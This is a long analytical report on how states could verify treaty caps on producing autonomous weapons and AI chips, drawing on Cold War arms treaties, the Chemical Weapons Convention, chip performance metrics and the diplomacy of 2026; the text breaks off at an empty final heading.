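# Verifying treaty limits on the production of autonomous weapons and AI chips

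## What a production cap is and what it means to verify one

A production cap is an agreed limit on how many units of a defined item a state may build in a given period. Verifying a cap means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping to it. This report is about whether states could verify caps on autonomous weapons and AI chips. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action after someone activates them. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and most of them are in data centres.

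As of December 2026, no treaty caps the production of autonomous weapons or AI chips. The evidence on how to verify such a cap comes from older arms treaties, detailed proposals, export control enforcement and technical studies. These sources differ considerably in strength, since a treaty under which inspectors worked for a decade is better evidence than an untested proposal.

A cap on autonomous weapons would directly restrict a military product, while a cap on AI chips would restrict computing capacity, which is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Most buyers of AI chips are companies.

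### Four kinds of limit

A production cap limits how many units a state may build, while a holdings limit restricts how many it may possess, however many it builds. A ban is a cap of zero. A limit on use restricts what a state may do with the item, without limiting the number of units.

| Kind of limit | Precedent | What a verifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Production cap | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922: a schedule for building replacement battleships | The total built in the period, at every site |
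| Holdings limit | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | The total in possession on a given date |
| Ban | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | That no unit exists; one confirmed find settles the matter |
| Limit on use | Protocol on incendiary weapons, 1980 | What happened in a particular attack |

Most treaties on conventional arms limited holdings, not output. The largest example, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, allowed each of two groups of states, in effect NATO and the Warsaw Pact, 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. A tank still being manufactured did not count. The 1996 agreement among the states of the former Yugoslavia copied its five categories. So inspectors have long practice in counting equipment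 at military bases and much less in counting it at factories. In the INF Treaty, the main modern exception, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles and promised to build no more.

Simple bookkeeping connects output to holdings:

> stock at year's end = stock at the start + units built + units imported − units exported − units lost or scrapped

Anyone who knows all but one of these terms can calculate the last. The terms matter differently for autonomous weapons and AI chips. Suppose a state builds 1.2 million small attack drones in a year of war and expends 1.1 million of them (the numbers are invented). Its stock grows by only 100,000. A holdings limit of 200,000 might not constrain the state, while a production cap of 200,000 would shut most of its factories.

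AI chips run for years, so a state's stock is roughly everything it has bought or built, less what it has retired. A production cap would slow the growth of that stock without reducing what states already have. Suppose one state starts with ten million chips and its rival with one million, and the cap lets each add a million a year. After five years they have fifteen million and six million. The first state then has 2.5 times as many chips as its rival instead of ten times as many, which it could object to, while the rival could object that it is still nine million chips behind. Newer chips do more arithmetic than older ones, so a cap might count H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) instead of chips.

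Limits on use are the hardest of the four to check from outside. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that AI algorithms leave no obvious outward marker as they run. An inspector who looks at a drone cannot easily tell whether a person or a program decides when it fires. Production caps on autonomous weapons share this difficulty, because inspectors have to distinguish the capped weapons from remotely piloted ones that may look identical. A cap on AI chips applies to a more tangible object, but it also has to define which chips are covered.

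### From definition to response

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by Mittelsteadt, defines verification as collecting and analysing information to reach "a judgement as to whether a party is complying with its obligations". Computer scientists use the same word for a separate activity, checking that software behaves as expected. Verifying a production cap would take six steps: define, declare, monitor, inspect, judge and respond.

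The parties first define what they are counting, over what period, and when a unit counts as produced. A chip might count when it is cut from the wafer, when a packaging plant joins it to its memory, or when an assembler installs it in a server. This choice determines where inspectors work. Each party then makes a baseline declaration, its first full statement of stocks and sites, and updates it at intervals. If a satellite photograph shows a new factory, the other side can check whether it was declared.

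Monitoring is continuous. It can use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, or people and instruments that the host has agreed to admit. Inspections are occasional visits to compare the declared figures with what is at the site. They may include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site, declared or not, that another party suspects.

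Governments take the last two steps, interpreting the evidence and responding to it. The evidence is seldom clear proof of a violation. A mismatch of 300 units may come from a clerical error, a dispute about the definition or a hidden production line, and governments have to decide which. They can then respond with a private question, a public accusation, sanctions, a matching build-up or withdrawal from the treaty.

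A failure early in this sequence is hard to repair later. If the definition leaves out a chip that does the same work under another name, inspectors who count the defined chips perfectly will find full compliance while computing capacity grows. Verification can also fail late in the sequence, if inspectors produce excellent evidence but governments have not agreed how to act on it.

### Detection in time

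No set of inspections can prove that a state has hidden nothing, and the usual standard does not ask for that. It goes back to Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense who led the American side in the early INF talks. In the passage that Mittelsteadt quotes, Nitze asked for enough to catch a move beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way". Detection had to come "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Arms controllers call this effective verification. As an inequality it reads:

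> detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout means leaving or breaking a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Breakout time runs from the production of the first forbidden unit until the cheater has a militarily significant advantage. Detection time starts at the same moment and ends when the other government accepts that a violation is under way, which may be long after its analysts first suspected one. Response time is how long the other government needs to cancel the advantage, for example by restarting its own production lines or fielding a defence.

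Suppose that 50,000 undeclared drones would give one side a real advantage, and that a hidden plant makes 2,000 a month. Breakout then takes 25 months. If the other side needs nine months to respond, it has 16 months to detect the plant. With a 10 per cent chance of detection each month, the chance of finding it in that time is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. If the plant makes 5,000 a month instead, breakout takes ten months, which leaves one month for detection and a 10 per cent chance of success. A bigger plant is probably easier to find, but the monthly chance of detection would have to rise from 10 to 81 per cent to give the other side the same chance of finding it in time.

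Inspection is therefore only one way of satisfying the inequality. The parties can also lengthen breakout time by dismantling spare production lines, or shorten response time by keeping some. These two measures conflict, because a dishonest state could use the lines it kept for a response to break out quickly, and outside observers could not tell it from an honest one.

An 81 per cent chance of detection is well short of certainty. Mittelsteadt assumed that any state with enough will and money could find a way to deceive inspectors, and concluded that verification is imperfect but not pointless. He added that it can also discourage cheating, because a government that cannot tell how likely it is to get caught may decide against a violation that inspectors would have missed. This is a weaker assurance than Nitze's, since it depends on how much risk the other government will accept, which nobody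 can inspect.

The standard's weak point is the phrase "militarily significant". For drones, planners can at least compare a hidden stock with the size of existing forces, and a small violation matters more when the cap is lower. For AI chips, there is no accepted figure for how many would be militarily significant. A government that expects extra computing capacity to bring a modest military gain can tolerate a fairly large error in the count, but one that fears its rival will reach a decisive AI system first may not tolerate any excess. In that case, breakout time shrinks towards zero and no inspection scheme can meet the standard.

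This worry has a nuclear parallel. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon argue that the graver the possible consequences of a technology, the harder governments find it to set worst cases aside. Fear of a Soviet first strike never quite left American planning. The corresponding fears in AI are that a system will escape control or that an adversary will cross a key threshold first. Panda and McKeon see good verification as a way out of worst-case planning. But the same fears arguably also make governments demand more of verification before they will rely on it.

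### Safeguards and arms control

Panda and McKeon also complained that writers on AI borrow from two different kinds of nuclear verification and move between them without noticing.

One is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes. Panda and McKeon call this intra-state verification: the agency looks inside a country's civilian industry to determine that it is civilian. Its central task is timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material that a state could turn into weapons. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It aims to detect the loss of such material within a month if it is fresh and within three months if it is in spent fuel. These figures quantify Nitze's inequality,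 and the agency could set them because physicists know roughly how much metal a bomb needs and how long the conversion takes.

The other is arms control, which Panda and McKeon call inter-state verification. States that have accepted the same restriction check one another, and the aim may be general transparency, assurance about a numerical limit, or assurance that nobody is testing. Panda and McKeon find no general form for it. Examples range from the INF Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors worked on each other's territory, to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose monitoring stations detect explosions from a distance. Remote monitoring suits nuclear tests because they shake the ground. A drone leaving an assembly hall produces no comparable signal, so verifying a production cap would probably require intrusive measures closer to those of the INF Treaty.

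A cap on autonomous weapons fits the arms control model fairly well. Each party would own the weapons, want to keep their workings secret, and be counting a rival's arms. According to Panda and McKeon, AI writers usually apply the safeguards model to the training and running of models inside a state. A chip cap would need elements of both models. Rival governments would make the commitment to each other, but companies would largely own the factories and data centres, so inspectors would need access to company records and premises, as the IAEA has at nuclear power stations.

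Even IAEA safeguards only partly resemble verification of a chip cap. Safeguards detect the diversion of nuclear material from permitted uses, and a state may run as many reactors as it likes if it accounts for the material. A chip cap would restrict the civilian product itself, so an honest company could put its government in breach by selling too many chips. Safeguards also don't involve counting a rival's weapons, because the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept them only on civilian facilities that they choose to offer.

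Technology has at times limited nuclear verification, but Panda and McKeon, who have experience in the nuclear field, judged that the main obstacles have been political, both at home and abroad. They expect the same for AI, though no AI agreement has yet tested this.

### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The main forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular arms through separate protocols. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The legal news service Jurist reported that the conference gave a group of governmental experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The parties left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until after the drafting.

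The convention works by consensus, and opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a significant step after more than ten years of talks, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Jurist's account of the dispute covers legal force and human control of targeting, but no limit on numbers. The experts may still address compliance, but their mandate points towards rules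 on which weapons are lawful and how armies may use them.

The United States and China hold separate talks on AI. Their delegations discussed it during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. The White House, which calls AI "super intelligence", promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026".

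It is unclear whether that round took place. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, with exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as scheduled for November and gave no result. By early December, no public report of a formal session or document from one had come to light.

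According to Bessent, the Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quoted him describing it in several ways. In one version, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower, since it would not cover a single drone strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The understanding is a limit on use, and the two sides have not yet completed the first step of defining it.

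None of this yet helps to count anything. An incident channel lets one side ask the other what has just happened, which could help governments to judge and respond, but it supplies no figures on production. Abiri made a similar point about AI safety in general, that such a channel is used only after something has gone wrong.

The limits in force on AI chips are American export controls, which restrict what one state sells to another but do not cap what either produces at home. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, which Reuters described as a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced one that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few because China was building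 up its own supply. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the summit left open.

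## Deciding which chips and weapons count

A cap needs a counting rule to determine which objects count and how much each one adds to the total. Inspectors can apply the rule only if it refers to things they can see or measure. They can check a tank's weight and the calibre of its gun, but not whether its designer meant it for attack or defence.

A careless definition also lets states evade a limit lawfully. Before the First World War, European states banned only poison gas released from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because the gas came out of canisters.

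### Counting rules in older treaties

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) relied on measurable features to define weapons. A battle tank, for instance, had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle. The parties also agreed in advance which existing models met the definitions. The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists them by name. Every version of a listed tank counted as that tank, so an inspector who recognised a T-72 did not need to weigh it. A party that brought a new type into service had to notify the others, and the parties had to start updating the lists within 60 days.

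Vehicles that shared a chassis but did different jobs were harder to classify. An armoured personnel carrier counted because it could carry an infantry squad, while a command post built on the same chassis did not. The protocol lists the uncounted vehicles separately as "look-alikes". The MT-LB, a lightly armoured carrier, could qualify as a look-alike if its owner removed the left-hand seats and welded the ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points, which left no room for a squad. Under the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors could demand that the hosts open a look-alike's doors and hatches, and could then look in from outside, though the hosts could cover sensitive equipment.

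Satellites can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, therefore used attribution. The parties assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that number, regardless of how many it actually carried (U.S. State Department, *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). For a new type, the number was the most re-entry vehicles (the casings that bring warheads back through the atmosphere) that a missile of that type had carried in a flight test. Simulated releases of re-entry vehicles during a test also counted.

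Most new designs also had a minimum warhead count, so that a state could not test a large missile with one warhead and later load it with more. The parties took 40 per cent of the weight the missile could throw (its throw-weight), divided it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, and rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a 300-kilogram re-entry vehicle would count as at least five warheads (1,600 ÷ 300 = 5.3). A party could claim a lower number for some existing types, but if it removed more than two warheads, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one.

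START also specified that an intercontinental missile began to count when it first left the factory, and a heavy bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building.

Attribution makes counting easier but less accurate. New START, the successor treaty, counted the actual warheads on missiles but counted each bomber as one warhead (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2018). The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule because it let each side deploy many more warheads than the official limit of 1,550. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that in one sense the rule overstated the number in operational deployment, but conceded that it undercounted if weapons stored at bomber bases should count too. The two groups agreed on the facts about bombers but disagreed about what "deployed" should mean.

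SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never brought into force, required aircraft of the same type to differ visibly if they had different roles. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) calls these features "functionally related observable differences". They had to be visible to national technical means and indicate whether an aircraft could do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union would have had six months after the treaty entered into force to add them to the 31 Myasishchev bombers it used as tankers, or the aircraft would have counted as bombers. The differences had to show that the tankers could not carry out a bomber's mission, so a painted stripe would not have been enough.

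Under SALT II, an unarmed drone did not count as a cruise missile if it looked different from one on the outside. But once a party had tested or deployed one vehicle of a type to deliver weapons, every vehicle of that type counted as a weapon.

### Measuring a chip

Type rules suit AI chips because factories make large numbers of chips to the same design. The difficulty is deciding how much each type should count.

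A limit on the number of chips is the easiest rule to check, but it treats weak and powerful chips alike. It would also reward manufacturers for making each chip larger. Nvidia already joins two pieces of silicon in a single package in its Blackwell generation, and the parties would have to decide whether to count that as one chip or two.

American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adopt the same formula:

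> TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip performs, in trillions per second. The formula doubles MacTOPS because each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. MacTOPS excludes the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros. An Nvidia H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it works about twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so its TPP hardly changes.

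A treaty body can add up chips of different models by converting them into H100-equivalents, which means dividing each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by 15,824. US export regulations already require a similar calculation. Applicants for AI hardware licences must add up the TPP of all the chips in each item, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026.

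Nvidia's products for China show how a company can design around such measures. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed its first controls on advanced computing chips, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They covered chips that scored at least 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept its chips' AI computing speed largely unchanged and slowed their connections to other chips. The A800 and H800 both exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100, the chips on which they were based.

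A year later the department rewrote the criteria in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). It dropped the connection test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop firms from avoiding the controls by selling many small chips instead of a large one. One of the new thresholds was 2,400 TPP, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

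By TPP, an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. But it has more memory (96 gigabytes to the H100's 80) and reads from it faster (4 terabytes a second to the H100's 3.35). This memory bandwidth often determines how fast a chip can run a trained language model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20 and for chips that matched its memory or connection speeds, though it allowed sales again within months. A rule based on memory bandwidth alone would miss chips that keep a model's data on the processor itself and hardly use external memory.

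A formula can fail even when manufacturers do not exploit it. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that American officials gave up their earlier measure of computer speed because it had not kept up with new designs. The old measure rated systems built from cheap, widely available processors as highly as specialised high-performance machines. The replacement counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI chips get most of their speed from arithmetic on much shorter numbers, so the replacement largely missed them.

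A treaty could combine several tests and count a chip by whichever gives the highest figure. This would make evasion harder but also cover more chips that nobody meant to limit. The 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from others, although current AI chips are recognisable by their large high-bandwidth memory and circuits for multiplying matrices.

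Inspectors would also have to decide how to count chips that run below their full speed. A manufacturer can lower a processor's performance score by switching off part of it, but that score understates what the chip can do if the owner can switch the part on again. A treaty could adapt START's rule on warhead platforms, though no chip treaty has done so. A slowed chip would then count at its full capacity unless the manufacturer had permanently disabled the extra circuits.

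### The thresholds in treaty proposals

None of the main proposals specifies how many chips a state may build each year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and found caps on chip production in only two. One was the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let a governing council limit annual output but leaves the figure open. The numbers in the proposals apply to how chips are used and how many may be in one place.

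Four of the eight give such numbers. One is by Scher and colleagues, and the other three, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Training limits cap the total arithmetic operations in a training run, while hardware limits cap operations per second. The H100 figures in brackets assume that each chip performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

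| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above | Hardware banned above | Hardware monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training of older models) | 10²² | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ per second (about 100 H100s) |
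| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

The compute limits in the bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because people know little about the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a limit of 10²⁴ operations because they expected models trained with less to be safe with the algorithms of 2025. The limit was also below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time.

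The hardware limit of sixteen H100s follows from the training limits. Working on 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the banned threshold of 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the hardware limit by accident.

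The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a task together. It also limits memory, so a cluster needs monitoring once it has more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the TPP limit alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s without monitoring, but the memory limit reduces this to 13. Owners could still evade the limit by splitting their chips between buildings and training over slow connections. An inspector who found 12 H100s in one building would have to find out whether they were working with another 12 elsewhere, and could not learn this by counting chips.

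### Why a useful threshold falls

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²², and 16 H100s could train it in about a week. The smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to a single H100 after two and a half years.

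The trend is an average, and a single advance can exceed it. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They therefore want to restrict algorithm research in addition to computing power, although they call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. Koopmanschap and Barten add that newer chips allow the same capacity to fit in smaller buildings, which are harder to find.

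Lowering the threshold each year would require continuing political agreement. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, so either government could block approval and let the change lapse if it benefited from the old threshold.

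A production cap would have even more trouble keeping up. If the parties allowed a million H100-equivalents a year and wanted each year's output to add no more capability than the last, they would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually, to about 12,000 after four years. Each improvement in software would also make every chip already in a data centre more useful, which no limit on new chips could prevent.

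How long a fixed cap on chips stays adequate depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, the cap becomes steadily less adequate as algorithms improve. If it is to keep two rivals roughly level, the cap could stand for longer, because shared progress in algorithms doesn't change the ratio between them. But a breakthrough that one side kept to itself would upset the balance without any extra chips.

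### Weapons that differ only in software

An autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one can have the same airframe and differ only in their software. Lamberth and Scharre note that an observer may see a weapon's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. Observable differences could distinguish bombers from tankers under SALT II because those aircraft need different equipment, whereas the two kinds of drone can be equipped identically.

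Some hardware gives partial evidence of autonomy. A drone with no radio or cable link to an operator cannot be under remote control when it attacks. But a link proves little, since the drone may still be able to attack on its own when the link is cut. An inspector could therefore identify some autonomous weapons with confidence, but could not rule out autonomy in drones that have a link.

Reading the software would help only until it changed. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a state could update its weapons after the inspectors had left, far more quickly than it could build another missile. As one remedy, they consider fixing the permitted program in read-only memory or in the circuits of a special-purpose chip. The difference in software would then be a physical one, like the welded racks in the MT-LB. Inspectors would still have to establish that nobody could replace the chip.

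The parties could avoid the problem by counting every armed uncrewed vehicle, whether a person or software controls it. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of prohibiting all small anti-personnel drones instead of only the autonomous ones. Several Cold War treaties likewise restricted whole classes of missile because checking which ones had nuclear warheads would have been harder. The SALT II type rule would have a similar effect, since once a state had tested one drone of a type in autonomous attack, every drone of that type would count. To apply the broader limit, an inspector would need only to establish that a vehicle has no crew and carries a weapon. Even that is difficult with small commercial drones, which soldiers can arm after the drones leave the factory. The cap would also restrict remotely piloted weapons, including ones that the parties find acceptable.

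A narrower rule would count only vehicles of a certain size, weight, endurance or payload. Inspectors can measure these features, but none of them shows whether a vehicle is autonomous, and designers can stay just under a limit, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip. A minimum weight would also miss the small, cheap drones that cause much of the concern about swarms. Onboard computing power may be a more direct measure, but recognising a target takes far less computing than training an AI model, and many civilian drones already carry processors to avoid obstacles.

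Lastly, the parties could define the weapon by its function, whatever it looks like. This definition is closest to what worries governments. Lamberth and Scharre are encouraged by the protocol on blinding lasers, which they judge has worked so far. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power. But it never required anyone to count anything. A functional definition would also cover some ship defence guns that have had automatic modes for decades. Many weapons let the operator choose between modes, so the same weapon could be autonomous in one attack and under human control in the next. An investigator might be able to find out which mode a crew used in a particular attack, but a factory inspector would have to decide whether to count the weapon before anyone had used it.

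## Declarations and data exchange

A baseline declaration lists a party's stocks and sites on a fixed date near the start of the treaty, and later notifications report any changes. Arms treaties have differed mainly in how much detail they required. Some required totals for each regiment, while others required the serial number of every missile.

### Tanks by regiment

Under the CFE treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, each party told the others how its land and air forces were organized, down to the brigade, regiment or air wing, plus any battalions and squadrons based separately. For each unit with equipment in the five categories the treaty limited, it gave the peacetime location, with coordinates, and the number of items. Parties also had to declare vehicles that looked like limited equipment but didn't count toward the limits.

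The protocol also covered weapons outside combat units. Parties listed weapons held in storage depots, repair units, training establishments and military airfields, and those awaiting disposal. They also reported tanks and guns belonging to internal security forces. They had to identify any site that normally held more than 15 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns awaiting export. A base that had lost all its declared equipment stayed on a separate list for three years if the armed forces still used it, so that other governments knew where to look for weapons that had been moved back. For equipment used only for research and development, parties reported just a national total.

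The first exchange took place when the parties signed the treaty in November 1990, and they had 90 days to correct their figures. They exchanged data again 30 days after the treaty entered into force, and then every 15 December. The December figures described holdings on the coming 1 January, so each government had to commit to them about two weeks in advance. Between exchanges, a party had to give at least 42 days' notice of a permanent change in the structure of its forces. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 per cent or more, the party had to report the new figure within five days.

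Parties also reported how much equipment had entered or left service in the past year, and how much had moved into or out of the area between the Atlantic and the Urals. Analysts could use these flows to check one year's declared stock against the next. The exchange lasted more than thirty years and included up to 30 states, though Russia suspended its participation in 2007.

A declaration can reveal a breach without any inspection. A leaked American cable about the December 2008 exchange, the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *CFE/CSBM*, reported that some of Azerbaijan's declared holdings were above its treaty limits. The evidence was Azerbaijan's own figures. (The cable was a corrected copy, because the first version had misstated the size of the excess.)

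The treaty's boundary was a weaker point. The British government published holdings data every year, and its *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings* (2016) states that the figures do not represent any country's total equipment, because the treaty covers only a specific area. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of tanks and other items east of the Urals, where it did not have to declare them. A cap on AI chips would have the same gap if it covered data centres on a party's own territory but not those its companies own abroad.

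### Missiles by serial number

New START covered far fewer objects, so the United States and Russia could follow them individually. Every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. The first START treaty had introduced these identifiers for missiles on mobile launchers. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* define the identifier as a non-repeating production number that the inspected party applies with its own technology. For missiles already in launch canisters, the number went on the canister.

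Under New START, each side updated the full database twice a year, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between updates, it notified the other side when a weapon moved or changed status, for example when a deployed missile went into storage. The U.S. Department of Defense published the standard forms, including one for a solid-fuelled missile leaving its factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports 19,852 notifications between February 2011 and spring 2020, or about six a day, and 328 inspections.

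New START did not limit missiles in storage, but the parties declared them. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the parties had to keep these missiles at specified facilities away from the launch sites, and the missiles' identifiers were meant to reduce concern about hidden stocks. A production cap would need similar arrangements for chips and drones built before it began. These would not count against the cap, but inspectors would need to distinguish them from new ones.

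Russia stopped sending data in February 2023, three years before the treaty expired. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American analysts without this data still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2024. But they thought it was probably close to the limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. Russia's last declared figure, from September 2022, was 1,549.

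Satellites and other national means could still rule out a large violation, while the data and inspections had helped rule out small ones. The State Department conceded that resuming the data exchanges and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number. This uncertainty matters more the closer a state is to the limit. With a declared total of 1,200, an error of a few dozen warheads would not have put compliance in doubt. States under a production cap would probably build right up to it, since they gain nothing from unused allowance, and small errors would then matter every year.

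### Declarations by chemical companies

Since companies own most AI chips, the closest precedent for declaring them is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans chemical weapons but allows industry to keep producing many of the chemicals used to make them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks but can be converted to mustard gas in one step.

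The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by the danger they pose and the extent of their civilian use, and sets lower declaration thresholds for the more dangerous ones. The threshold for a plant site is one kilogram a year of the incapacitating agent BZ, one tonne of thiodiglycol, or 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical such as phosgene, which the plastics industry uses in bulk. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals must also declare their production, with some exceptions, because they could often switch to making more dangerous chemicals. These declarations open about 5,000 industrial sites in some 80 countries to inspection.

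Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report to a national authority, which passes the data to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Each party's first declaration is due 30 days after the convention enters into force for it. After that, the party reports past production within 90 days of the end of each year and sends its plans for scheduled chemicals before the next year begins. Schedule 3 producers give only a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, which protects commercial secrets but would be useless for checking a numerical cap. The convention does cap the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedule 1, at a total of one tonne per state for permitted purposes such as medical research. States must also give much more detail about the facilities that make these chemicals.

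The system took time to work. The United States submitted its main industry declarations in 2000, three years late, because Congress first had to pass a law requiring companies to report. Exporters and importers both declare their transfers of scheduled chemicals, which should allow the organisation to match them, but the two figures still often disagree. One country's customs service may count a mixture that another ignores, or a shipment may leave in December and arrive in January. Honest parties produce so many mismatches that inspectors can't treat every one as a sign of cheating.

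### How a declaration exposes cheating

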